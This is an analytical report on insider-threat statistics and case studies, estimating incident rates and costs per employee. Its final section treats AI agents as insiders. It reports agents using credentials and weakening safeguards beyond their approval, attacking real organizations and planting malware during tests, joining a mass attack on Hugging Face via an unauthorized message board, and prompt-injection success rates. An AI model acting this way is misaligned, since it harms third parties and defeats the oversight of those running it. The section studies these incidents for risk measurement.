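In misuse breaches, end users make up 54% of the insiders whose role is known. The rest include developers, system administrators and managers. The managers usually want something that will benefit them at a future employer.

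We estimate from the sample sizes that end users caused at least 76% of the error breaches. The chart of roles in error breaches covers 861 cases and the chart for misuse covers 89, which leaves 50 of the 1,000 breaches for other causes. End users caused about 750 of the 1,000, including 48 of the misuse cases. Even if they also caused all 50 of the other breaches, they would have caused 652 of the errors. The estimate assumes that all three charts draw on the same set of breaches.

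Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 54% and 76%, since the margin of error for 89 cases is about ten points. Missing data might explain it. Verizon's analysts know the role of the person responsible in 49% of error breaches but only 12% of misuse breaches, and investigators may be more likely to record that role when the person is an administrator.

### Why shares don't show the risk per person

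Suppose the invented company with 2,000 employees has 1,900 end users and 40 system administrators. Over many years it has 100 insider breaches, in the same proportions as in Verizon's files. End users cause 75 of them, or about four for every 100 end users. Administrators cause 19, or about 48 for every 100 administrators. An administrator is then about 12 times as likely as an end user to cause a breach, even though end users cause most of the breaches.

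The result depends on how many administrators there are. With 200 administrators and 1,740 end users, an administrator would be only about twice as likely as an end user to cause a breach. The risk per person would be equal if administrators made up a fifth of the two groups combined, but few companies outside the technology industry would come close to that share. Verizon's files don't include how many people the victims employed in each role.

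If administrators pose a higher risk per person, the reason may be their access rather than carelessness. Verizon's analysts point out that administrators and developers tend to have access to more data and hold more powerful accounts. An administrator's mistake can expose a whole database on the internet, while a clerk's usually sends one letter to the wrong address and may never appear in Verizon's data.

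### Fraud, theft and sabotage in CERT's cases

CERT's researchers have studied when in their careers insiders turn against an employer, which Verizon's files don't show. They have collected individual cases for more than two decades, many from court records and investigators, and they group most of the malicious ones into fraud, theft of intellectual property and sabotage.

| Type of case | Typical role | Typical timing | Recorded loss |
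|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Clerks, customer service staff and managers | During employment, often for years | About $112,000 for non-managers and $200,000 for managers, in a study of US financial companies |
| Theft of intellectual property | Scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople | Mostly within about a month of resigning | Often unknown, because designs and source code are hard to value |
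| Sabotage | System administrators and other technical staff | Often after dismissal or resignation | From $500 to tens of millions of dollars, in a study of 49 cases |

The sabotage study by CERT and the US Secret Service covered incidents from 1996 to 2002. Of the insiders, 86% had held technical jobs and 59% had already left the organization. A dismissed administrator who deletes files through his old account is therefore a typical saboteur, although Verizon would classify him as an outsider.

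The fraud cases look very different. In the financial sector study, 67 insiders mostly used the access their jobs required, and their employers took almost three years on average to notice. Managers caused larger losses than their subordinates, perhaps because they could approve larger transactions and faced fewer checks. All of these people acted deliberately, so intent can't explain why the fraud cases differ.

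These cases are not a random sample of malicious insiders, because incidents that companies never report to the police are unlikely to appear in court records. In the 2005 American survey, few victims of intellectual property theft reported it to law enforcement.

The timing of known thefts may also partly reflect when employers look for them. Verizon's analysts recommend reviewing the recent activity of people with sensitive access when they resign, and report that this check has caught many breaches. But a company that checks only departing employees could easily miss someone who copies files for years and stays in the job.

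### Whether a few people cause most violations

Companies that monitor employees' behavior have told Verizon for years that a small group of people commits many of the policy violations. Verizon's analysts accept this, but they don't say how small the group is or what share of the violations it commits.

Even if all employees were equally risky, chance alone would produce some concentration of violations among a small share of them. If 1,000 employees with the same low risk commit 100 violations in a year, about 95 people, fewer than 10% of the staff, will have committed all of them.

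Repeat violations are better evidence. In this example, we would expect only about five people to commit two or more violations in a year. If the company found 30 such people, some employees would almost certainly be riskier than others. Their jobs might still explain the difference, since a salesperson who sends files to customers all day has far more chances to break a rule than someone who rarely handles files.

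Other violations are widespread. Verizon reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI services on company devices, and that 67% of users do so through non-company accounts. If both percentages apply to the same people, about 30% of all employees use AI this way, which is a violation if their employer forbids it.

Verizon's analysts also worry about employees whom outsiders could blackmail. NetClean, which detects illegal and harmful material on work computers, analyzed data from almost 270,000 computers and found that about one in 500 employees had opened extremist, violent or exploitative content on a work device. This may be a good reason for an employer to act, but it doesn't show that any of these employees caused a breach.

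### People hired under false names

North Korean IT workers differ from the other insiders because they begin deceiving the employer before they have any access. A worker applies for a remote job under a stolen identity and passes the interviews. The employer ships a laptop to an address in the country where the worker claims to live. An accomplice there keeps it running alongside many others in a "laptop farm", and the worker controls it from abroad.

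Most of the jobs are in software, especially front-end, full-stack and blockchain development. These software jobs often come with access to source code. As employers have become more suspicious of applicants for them, the workers have also begun to apply for jobs in human resources and marketing.

Several experts told Verizon's analysts that companies had discovered some of their best new recruits were using false identities. An employer that watches for poor performance or unusual behavior could therefore miss them. Verizon's main advice is to verify applicants' identities at several points during hiring.

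Verizon's estimate of a few thousand workers is uncertain. It depends on how many stolen identities the workers have used, so the number of active workers is lower if some of those identities are no longer in use. Companies don't have to disclose that they hired one of these workers, so nobody can check the estimate against a list of victims. Staff from DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, were among Verizon's research partners for the 2026 report.

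It is also unclear how much harm the workers do beyond collecting salaries under false pretenses. Some industry sources suggest that the workers help North Korean hackers get into the systems of the companies that employ them, but Verizon's analysts didn't have enough data to confirm this.

### Coinbase's support agents

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, gave support staff outside the United States access to customer records. Criminals paid several of them to hand over data. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025), the data included names, addresses, partial bank account numbers and images of government IDs, but no passwords or private keys.

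Fox Business' *Coinbase estimates cyberattack could cost crypto exchange up to $400M* reports that the company received an email on 11 May 2025 demanding $20 million to keep the data private. Coinbase refused to pay, dismissed the staff involved and reported them to law enforcement. White, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, points out that Coinbase's filing showed it had been dealing with the problem for months before the email. She adds that some of the agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year.

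Coinbase expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million, including voluntary reimbursements to customers, according to The Block's *Coinbase estimates $180M to $400M in costs tied to customer data breach* (2025). Fortune (2025) gives the same range. Coinbase made this forecast within days of the ransom demand, before the final cost was known. The investigation continued for months, and Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports an arrest that December.

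Some datasets might not count the case as an insider breach. Coinbase describes the people involved as contractors or employees, and VERIS would class any who worked for an outsourcing company as partners.

### A marketing employee at Desjardins

An employee in the marketing department of Desjardins, a financial cooperative based in Quebec, took data on almost 9.7 million people. He had no permission to see the personal information in the cooperative's banking database, but colleagues with permission copied it to a shared drive that the whole department could open, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Desjardins’ compliance with PIPEDA following a breach of personal information* (2020).

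For at least 26 months, from March 2017 to May 2019, a Desjardins employee used his own scripts to collect files, moved them to his work computer and copied them to USB keys. Desjardins had checked his background before hiring him, and he had signed a confidentiality agreement. The company described him as a skilled employee whom many colleagues relied on. An internal risk analysis had already identified the risk of data theft by USB key, but the company hadn't yet blocked personal devices. Laval police discovered the theft during a separate investigation.

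His colleagues made the theft much larger than his own access would have allowed. The commissioner's office describes a type of insider who breaks rules intentionally but without malice, such as an employee who copies personal information to an open shared directory to work faster. This is convenience misuse, like the account manager's email, and on its own it might never have been noticed.

The cost depends on what we include:

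- Desjardins first estimated C$70 million and later C$108 million, mostly for credit monitoring and other protection for its members, according to Investment Executive's *Desjardins Group says 2019 theft of 4.2 million members’ data*.
- Desjardins also agreed to pay up to C$200.9 million to settle class actions. Desjardins' *Privacy breach* (2022) announced the court's approval. If the two amounts don't overlap and claimants received the maximum, the total would be about C$309 million.
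- Selwyn, in *Desjardins pays CAD 959.7 million after employee leaks information*, gives a much higher total as of February 2023. It includes the cost of fixing several failures in risk management that regulators had identified.

The highest figure is a poor measure of the harm the employee did, because part of it paid for improvements that Desjardins should have made anyway. The employee's gains were probably tiny by comparison. One buyer allegedly admitted paying C$40,000 for lists of members.

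### The Ministry of Defence's spreadsheet

In February 2022, an official at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the ministry. It listed Afghans who had applied for resettlement in Britain, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban for working with British forces. The official had a legitimate reason to share some of the data, but the file contained details of about 18,700 applicants, according to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025). Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak* reports that the sender thought the file covered about 150 people and hadn't noticed the hidden rows.

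The MoD learned of the leak 18 months later, in August 2023, when details of ten people appeared on Facebook. A court order kept the incident secret until July 2025. Meanwhile, the government set up a secret resettlement scheme for people the leak had put at high risk who didn't qualify for any other scheme.

The MoD estimates that this scheme will cost about £850 million, but the National Audit Office says the ministry hasn't provided enough evidence for it to be confident in that figure. According to the UK Defence Journal, the estimate also leaves out compensation and any legal costs above £2.5 million.

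However, the estimate may include people who would have come to Britain anyway. It is based on 7,355 people being eligible because of the leak. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026) lowers that number to 4,926, mainly because the MoD found that many of the others qualified under an existing scheme. If costs fell in proportion, the leak would account for about £570 million. The report's total of £5.7 billion covers all Afghan resettlement since 2021, not just the leak.

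The government's own decisions also affected the cost. An independent review in 2025 found that being on the list was unlikely to be enough to make someone a Taliban target, and it called the scheme an extremely significant response to a potentially limited additional risk. But in 2023 ministers didn't know who had the file, and people could have died if the government had waited to find out.

The Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth* (2026) examines the leak and the resettlement schemes. According to Vibe 107.6, the committee blamed unsuitable tools, poor training and weak procedures rather than one person's mistake. The unit handling the applications had 49 data breaches between 2021 and 2025. This supports the committee's view, since replacing one careless official would probably not have prevented most of them.

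### The Northern Irish police release

The Police Service of Northern Ireland made a similar mistake in August 2023, after a member of the public asked how many officers and staff the force had at each rank. The employees who prepared the answer were entitled to use personnel records, but the spreadsheet they released had a hidden sheet with the surname, initials, rank or grade, and place of work of about 9,500 people. The spreadsheet was on a public website for roughly two and a half hours.

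Publication was dangerous because paramilitary groups still target police officers in Northern Ireland. The force estimated in 2023 that extra security and legal claims could cost up to £240 million. The UK Information Commissioner later fined it £750,000. A study that counted only regulatory penalties would therefore miss almost all of the expected cost.

### Intent and the reach of access

The table compares the four cases. Costs per person are the cost estimate divided by the number of people whose data the insider exposed.

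| Case | Intent | People exposed | Cost estimate | Cost per person | Source of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Malicious | Up to 1% of monthly users | $180–400 million | – | Company, in The Block |
| Desjardins | Malicious | 9.7 million | C$108 million, before the settlement | C$11 | Company, in Investment Executive |
| Ministry of Defence | Negligent | 18,700 applicants | £850 million | £45,000 | Ministry, in National Audit Office |
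| Police Service of Northern Ireland | Negligent | About 9,500 | Up to £240 million | Up to £25,000 | Police force |

The most expensive case was an accident rather than one of the two thefts, so intent doesn't explain the size of the losses. The number of people exposed doesn't explain it either, since Desjardins lost data on about 500 times as many people as the MoD did and spent far less.

The harm depends more on which data an insider can access and what others could do with it. Desjardins could offer its members credit monitoring, but that wouldn't protect an Afghan interpreter from the Taliban, so the MoD moved people and their families to another country.

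Insiders may be able to reach much more data than their job descriptions suggest. The Desjardins employee obtained records that he had no right to see, and the MoD official sent thousands of records without knowing they were there. None of the four cases required administrator rights, so an employer that closely monitors its administrators but ignores shared drives and spreadsheets would have missed them all.

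Intent may still matter because it affects how fully someone uses their access. A careless employee sends a file once, whereas the Desjardins thief collected data for more than two years, and the criminals who bribed Coinbase's agents chose data that would help them deceive customers.

Four hand-picked cases aren't enough to settle the question. All four became public partly because they were serious, so they don't show how often insiders with equally wide access cause low-cost incidents. The comparison also can't separate the effect of intent from the effect of the kind of organization, because both accidents happened at British public bodies with lists of people who might face violence, and both thefts happened at financial companies with customer records. If a thief had sold the MoD's spreadsheet to the Taliban, the cost might have been much higher than £850 million.

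A better test would compare many mistakes and thefts involving similar data and similar access, including those that cost little. IBM's breach study comes closest because it covers only medium-sized breaches. Breaches by malicious insiders cost 36% more than breaches caused by insider error, a small gap compared with the difference between C$11 and £45,000 per person. But IBM doesn't report what access the insiders had, so the 36% may partly reflect thieves taking more sensitive data.

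## From counted incidents to a rate per employee

Dividing the Ponemon Institute's averages by an assumed workforce of 10,000 gives about two insider incidents a year for every 1,000 employees. A random-sample survey of British businesses gives a rate about 300 times lower. Neither rate includes incidents that nobody noticed.

### What a share leaves out

Insiders caused 12% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, but two companies with that share can have very different numbers of insider breaches per employee. If both have 1,000 employees, and one has 25 breaches a year while the other has 250, insiders cause three breaches a year at the first and 30 at the second.

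Verizon has data on organizations in 145 countries but doesn't report how many people they employ. The roughly 2,700 insider breaches would be 0.27 per 1,000 employees if these organizations employ 10 million people, or 0.027 if they employ 100 million. Either rate would apply only to organizations that had an incident.

An average share can also hide large differences between organizations. The security magazine CSO conducted the *2010 CyberSecurity Watch Survey* (2010) with CERT, the US Secret Service and the consultancy Deloitte. Respondents whose organizations had security events attributed an average of 26% of those events to insiders, but the median was 1%. A minority of organizations with very high percentages must have raised the average.

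### The formula

To calculate a rate, we need the number of employees, the length of the period and the chance that an incident enters the count:

> rate = counted incidents ÷ (employees × years × probability that an incident is detected and recorded)

The invented company's recorded rate under VERIS was 1.5 per 1,000 employees. If it noticed and recorded only half of its insider incidents, the true rate was 3 per 1,000.

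No source in this field measures the probability that an insider incident is counted. Anyone who divides counted incidents by the number of employees without it assumes that every incident was counted, so the resulting rate is a minimum, as long as insiders caused all the counted incidents.

Small companies also need several years of records to estimate their rate. At a rate of 2 per 1,000 employees a year, a company with 100 employees would have no insider incidents in about four years out of five, so a single year without one is weak evidence of how careful or honest its staff are.

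### A company with 10,000 employees

The Ponemon Institute reports averages of 13.8 negligent and 6.3 malicious incidents per organization. At a company with 10,000 employees, that would be 1.38 negligent and 0.63 malicious incidents per 1,000 employees a year. About one employee in 1,600 would cause a malicious incident each year, if nobody caused more than one.

The 10,000 is an assumption, because the institute's summary doesn't give the average number of employees. DTEX says only that the organizations had between 500 and more than 75,000. The choice matters a lot:

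| Assumed employees | Negligent incidents per 1,000 | Malicious incidents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6 | 12.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.38 | 0.63 |
| 75,000 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The first and last rows are unrealistic because they use the same number of incidents for small and large organizations. The institute does not publish incident counts by company size, so any count for a particular size is a guess.

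### The same company in a random sample

In the random sample surveyed for DSIT, 6% of large British businesses reported at least one incident of unauthorized access by staff. If incidents happen independently and every large business faces the same risk, that corresponds to about 0.062 incidents per business. For a business with 10,000 employees, this is 0.0062 incidents per 1,000 employees. The Ponemon Institute's rate for negligent and malicious incidents together is 2.01 per 1,000, about 325 times as high.

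One reason is that the institute studied only organizations with at least one material insider incident. If 6% of companies are like those and the rest have no incidents, the average over all companies falls from 2.01 to 0.12 per 1,000. This accounts for a factor of about 17.

CSO's survey shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Insiders had attacked 51% of the organizations that had any security event. But only 60% of the surveyed organizations had such an event, so insiders had attacked about 31% of all those surveyed.

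The remaining factor of about 20 comes from repeat incidents. The British calculation assumes about one incident per affected business, while the organizations Ponemon studied averaged 20. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that British businesses hit by cybercrime had a median of three crimes and a mean of 19. If insider incidents recurred as often, the British rate would be 0.018 per 1,000 using the median and 0.11 using the mean. The second figure almost matches the adjusted Ponemon rate, but this is probably a coincidence, because most of those crimes were phishing, which can reach the same company every week.

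The two sources also have different thresholds for what counts as an incident. The institute counts employees who forget to install updates or who ignore policies on confidential data, while the British survey covers only unauthorized access. That should make the institute's count higher. But the British survey also counts incidents that had no effect, and medium and large businesses reported a median cost of just £30 for their most disruptive breach of any kind. A survey that includes such minor events should find more incidents than a study in which the average incident costs about $745,000, but it finds far fewer. This is another reason to doubt that the institute's organizations are typical.

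Company size also explains part of the gap. DSIT's large businesses start at 250 employees, and most have far fewer than 10,000. If they average 1,000, the British rate rises to 0.062 per 1,000 employees, about a thirtieth of the Ponemon rate.

### Small companies in the Netherlands

*Insider Threats Among Dutch SMEs* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) reports a survey of 496 owners and managers of small and medium-sized Dutch companies. Respondents reported how many incidents their company had, so there is no need to convert a count of companies into a count of incidents. They came from an online panel, so the sample isn't strictly random, but it includes companies with no incidents.

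The researchers asked about malicious, negligent and well-meaning insiders. They defined negligent insiders as those who pursue their own interests without meaning harm, and well-meaning insiders as those who pursue the organization's interests but could harm it by accident. In the 12 months before the survey, 7.1% of the companies had at least one incident involving any of the three kinds.

The answers from those 35 companies add up to at least 87 incidents, with at least 25 malicious, 26 negligent and 36 well-meaning. Accidental incidents (negligent and well-meaning) outnumber malicious ones by about 2.5 to 1, a much lower ratio than in Australia's breach notifications.

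Moneva and Leukfeldt don't give the average number of employees, but they limited the survey to companies with fewer than 250. If every company had 249, the rate would be 0.70 incidents per 1,000 employees, including 0.20 malicious ones, and a lower average would make both rates higher. With an average of 25, they would be about 7.0 and 2.0. Those rates are higher than the Ponemon rates for a company with 10,000 employees, even though most of the Dutch companies had no incidents.

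A low threshold for what counts as an incident probably explains much of this. The Dutch questions cover acts that *could* harm the organization, and some incidents cost less than €500. The count of malicious incidents also depends on very few companies, since three of the 12 that reported any had at least 13 of the 25 incidents.

Moneva and Leukfeldt also cite a random-sample survey by Cardiff University, in which 4.1% of organizations had an insider incident with a cyber component over three years. If each affected organization had one incident, an average of about 1.4% of organizations were affected per year, close to DSIT's 1% for all businesses.

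| Source | Companies included | Incidents per 1,000 employees a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute | Only those with a material insider incident | 2.01 | 10,000 employees |
| Ponemon Institute, adjusted | All | 0.12 | 6% of companies are affected |
| DSIT | All large businesses | 0.0062 | 10,000 employees, about one incident per affected business |
| DSIT | All large businesses | 0.062 | 1,000 employees, about one incident per affected business |
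| Moneva and Leukfeldt | All small and medium-sized companies | At least 0.70 | 249 employees |

### Where incidents drop out

An incident is counted only if somebody detects it, attributes it to an insider and reports it to whoever keeps the count. The probability in the formula is the product of the chances of detection, attribution and reporting.

Malicious acts are the insider incidents most likely to be missing from the count because they go undetected. Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues point out in *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) that many attacks by malicious insiders are harder to detect than attacks by outsiders.

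Many mistakes also go unnoticed, for other reasons. The person who receives a misdirected salary list may delete it without telling anyone, and an employee who left a folder open to the public may quietly close it. In the Dutch survey, 13% of respondents didn't know whether they'd had a malicious incident, 21% didn't know about negligent ones, and 22% didn't know about well-meaning ones. The lower figure for malice doesn't prove that managers detect malice better, because a manager who has noticed nothing may answer "no".

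In the Cardiff survey, organizations with a security manager were more likely to report an insider incident. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that these managers may detect incidents that others miss, or that organizations hire them after an incident.

**Attribution.** In CSO's survey, respondents didn't know who caused an average of 24% of security events. If insiders caused the same proportion of these as of the others, their share of all events rises from 26% to 34%. If they caused all the unattributed events, it rises to 50%.

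Malicious insiders can hide their identity by using other people's accounts. Of the organizations with insider crimes, 33% said an insider had used a shared account, and 28% said an insider had compromised an account. An investigator who sees only the account name could easily blame a colleague or an outsider.

Respondents can also misjudge intent. One Dutch manager reported an incident as negligent even though the employee had used the company's confidential information to start a business. CERT's researchers would probably call that theft of intellectual property.

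Organizations in CSO's survey handled an average of 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. They handled 13% internally with legal action, notified the police of 10% and filed a civil suit over 5%. In the 2014 survey, 75% handled insider events internally, according to Proofpoint's *Insider Security Incidents*. The Software Engineering Institute's *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017) found little change between 2014 and 2015.

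Collections of court cases, like much of CERT's, can therefore include only a small part of what insiders do. Suppose organizations detect 50% of malicious acts, identify the source of 76% of those, and take legal action over 28% of the acts whose source they identify. Only about 11% of malicious acts would then leave a legal record, and a rate based on court cases would be about nine times too low. The 50% is invented, and the other two percentages come from CSO's survey, although the 76% covers events of all kinds.

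The missing cases probably differ from the recorded ones. When respondents explained why they hadn't referred an event for legal action, 37% said the damage was too small, 35% lacked evidence, 29% couldn't identify the person responsible and 15% worried about bad publicity. These answers also cover attacks by outsiders, but they suggest that court files overstate the share of expensive incidents and understate the share committed by people who hid what they did.

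Police and court records also leave out most mistakes, because sending an email to the wrong person is rarely a crime. Regulators' counts include many mistakes with personal data but few thefts of company secrets. An incident that a company handles internally can still appear in a regulator's count or a survey, so the 72% doesn't apply to every source.

All of these percentages come from people with an interest in security. CSO sent invitations to its readers and members of the Secret Service's electronic crime task forces, and 523 people replied.

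### Reviews of departing staff

Theis (2020), in *Insider Threat or Insider Risk*, a CERT presentation, lists an announced resignation among the warning signs of intellectual property theft.

There is little evidence on how much employers find by checking departing staff. In CSO's survey, 31% of organizations monitored the online activity of higher-risk employees, such as those who were disgruntled or had resigned. Of the 96 respondents who rated this measure, 16% said it had helped to detect a criminal and 43% said it had helped to dismiss an employee or contractor. For employee monitoring in general, the figures were 18% and 49%.

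Watching high-risk employees therefore wasn't clearly better than watching everyone. But it may still catch more people for the same effort, since the company watches far fewer employees. The survey doesn't show how many people each company monitored, and it groups disgruntled employees with those who had resigned.

These checks also change the count. Suppose employees at a company of 10,000 commit eight thefts a year, and the company detects two. It then starts reviewing everyone who resigns, and detects five. The recorded rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 employees, but the true rate stays at 0.8. A manager who looked only at the records would think theft had more than doubled.

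To find out whether departing employees really steal more, a company could review a random sample of those who stay just as thoroughly.

### Correcting a share for unequal detection

Unequal detection distorts shares as well as rates. Of every 100 breaches in Verizon's 2026 files, insiders caused 12 and others caused 88. If an insider breach is half as likely to be recorded as any other, there were actually 24 insider breaches for every 88 others, and the true insider share is 24 out of 112, or about 21%.

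The corrected share depends heavily on how likely insider breaches are to enter the files compared with other breaches. It is 35% if they are a quarter as likely, and 6% if they are twice as likely, perhaps because the law requires organizations to disclose mistakes.

The correction may also differ for mistakes and deliberate acts. About 8 of the 12 insider breaches were errors, and we can treat the other 4 as deliberate. If errors are as likely to be recorded as outsiders' breaches but deliberate acts are only a quarter as likely, there are really 16 deliberate acts for every 8 errors and 88 other breaches. The insider share is again 21%, but deliberate acts make up two-thirds of it instead of one-third.

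A corrected share still doesn't give a rate. The share is 21% whether the files contain 10% of insider breaches and 20% of other breaches, or 40% and 80%, but the true number of insider breaches is four times as high in the first case.

### Expected loss per employee

The expected annual loss per employee is the annual incident rate per employee multiplied by the average cost of an incident. In the high case, which uses the Ponemon Institute's figures and assumes 10,000 employees, malicious incidents cost about $470 per employee a year and negligent ones about $1,030, for a total of $1,500.

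The low case uses the British survey, in which 95% of medium and large businesses put the cost of their most disruptive breach at £10,000 or less (about $13,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound). At that cost and a rate of 0.0062 incidents per 1,000 employees, the expected loss is about eight cents per employee.

Combining each rate with each cost shows which of the two matters more:

| Incidents per 1,000 employees | At $13,000 per incident | At $745,545 per incident |
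|---|---|---|
| 0.0062 | $0.08 | $4.60 |
| 2.01 | $26 | $1,500 |

Changing the rate multiplies the loss by about 325, compared with about 57 for changing the cost. The rate therefore accounts for most of the range, mainly because of which companies are included in the average and how often their incidents recur.

IBM's average of $4.92 million for a malicious insider breach, which Carrier Management quotes, is too high to use here because the rate includes much smaller incidents. At 0.63 incidents per 1,000 employees, that average would put the company's yearly cost from malicious insiders alone at $31 million, well above the Ponemon Institute's $19.5 million for all insider incidents.

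Adjusting the rate for undetected incidents creates a similar problem. If a company detects half of its incidents, the true rate is twice the recorded one, but the loss isn't necessarily twice as high. The company doesn't investigate or contain incidents it hasn't noticed, so it avoids most of the costs that the Ponemon Institute measures. It may still lose customers to a competitor that has its designs, and that loss could be larger than all the others.

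Including companies without a serious incident lowers the high case too. It falls from $1,500 to about $90 per employee if 6% of companies are affected, as in DSIT's survey of large businesses, or to about $500 if a third are, as in PwC's survey of its clients.

Even a correct expected loss would poorly predict the loss in a single year. In CSO's survey, organizations that had security events lost an average of $394,700 to cybercrime of all kinds, but the median loss was $10,000.

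## How AI agents with broad permissions compare

AI developers have begun to publish counts of what their agents do without permission, but most of these counts come from security tests rather than ordinary work. The closest figure to a workplace rate comes from OpenAI, which replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks in simulation. Its monitoring software flagged serious unwanted behavior by GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, 34 times, or about once every 1,600 tasks.

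### The case for treating agents as insiders

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, accounts and data to carry out tasks for someone. Suppose the account manager with the unfinished report gives the job to an agent and signs it in to her mailbox and the customer database. If the agent then sends the customer records to her private address, the company's logs will show an authorized account opening authorized files and sending an email, much as they would if she had done it herself.

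The main reason to treat agents as insiders is that somebody in the organization gives them access, they use legitimate credentials, and their actions resemble normal work. Defenses that only block outsiders won't stop them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, similarly warns in its *Incident Report* (2026) of harm from agents that have privileged access and exceed their authorized scope.

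However, the definitions in use were written for people. An analyst using VERIS would probably record the account manager as the actor behind the email. Some incidents that agents caused may therefore already be counted as human error or misuse.

An agent can also be an insider to one organization and an outsider to another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were insiders only at OpenAI, which had given them access to its computers.

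That case could also be counted in the wrong statistics, because the victim was an AI company. A count of "AI breaches" may include thefts of data from AI systems, attacks in which criminals use AI, and incidents that agents cause. OpenAI distinguishes malicious use of a model from unauthorized actions that a model takes without a malicious user. Only incidents in which an agent exceeds its permissions or an outsider takes control of it are comparable to insider incidents.

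### Counterparts to the four kinds of insider incident

| Type | Human example | Agent counterpart | What is hard to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A clerk mails a salary list to the wrong customer | An agent misreads a request and deletes the wrong records | Whether the request was clear |
| Convenience misuse | An account manager mails records to her private address | An agent gets around an access control to finish a task | Whether it had grounds to assume permission |
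| Malice | An engineer copies designs for a competitor | An agent works toward a harmful aim that nobody gave it | Whether its written reasoning shows what drove its actions |
| Account takeover | An outsider uses an employee's password | An outsider steers the agent with instructions hidden in an email or web page | Whether it would have done the same without them |

If an employee tells an agent to steal records, the employee is the malicious insider and the agent is the tool.

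Most of the serious behavior described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) resembles convenience misuse. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra used a service's secret credential to read internal messages. In another, it weakened a safeguard to complete an urgent release. In both cases, the user wanted the result but hadn't approved the method. OpenAI attributes such behavior mainly to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

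OpenAI has a separate severity level for actions that belong to a broader harmful plan, which is the category closest to malice. Neither Astra nor the older GPT-5.6 Sol received a flag at that level in the simulation.

The best figures on account takeover come from tests of *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read. Gray Swan, a security testing company, tried 1,810 selected attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can't turn these percentages into an annual rate without knowing how often attackers will try.

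### Where intent is hard to assign

Even with a full record of an agent's actions and written reasoning, investigators may disagree about its intent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed its explanation within months. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during tests. The company said the models had mistaken the real systems for part of an exercise, and it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures.

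Anthropic (2026) later withdrew that claim. The company now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward concluding that the systems were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. It regrets relying only on what a model wrote to make strong claims about what the model believed.

Anthropic's researchers tested the explanation by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with some of the evidence changed. Claude Mythos 5 usually continued its attack when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

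Opus 4.7's behavior therefore looks more like a careless mistake about permission, and Mythos 5's more like recklessness. Investigators can't rerun an employee's decision with one fact changed, as they can with a model's. But the results are still hard to interpret. An internal research model had stopped its attack on its own after concluding that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

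According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI likewise said its models had shown no malicious intent toward Hugging Face and were only trying to solve the test they had been given. That may well be true, but the systems cost about as much to investigate and repair either way. Analysts could record what an agent did and what it had permission to do, and list the motive as unknown when the evidence is weak.

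### Counts from security tests

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. All 19 actions targeted real people or organizations on the internet. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human reviewer rejected. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted limits. The error doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

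The 8% average combines very different rates across models. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had none in a combined 44 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material it had left online, so counting actions instead of runs would make the problem look more widespread than it was.

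Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six of the runs. In August, the company discovered a batch of transcripts that the review had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. The seven runs involved in the four incidents were all cybersecurity tests without the usual cyber safeguards. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

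One outcome was access to a database with several hundred rows of one company's data. In another incident, Mythos 5 put malicious software online. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic's figures give very different rates depending on which collection of records is used. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The larger collection includes training runs, logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. Neither rate applies to an office, where agents aren't normally told to break into a computer.

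More agents took part in the Hugging Face incident than in any of these. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's models were operating under reduced safeguards. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (58%) had joined the attack. The 1,200 had all exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, so the percentage doesn't apply to all the agents OpenAI was testing. Fortune (2026) reports that the investigation covered only events between 7 and 13 July.

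### Counts closer to ordinary work

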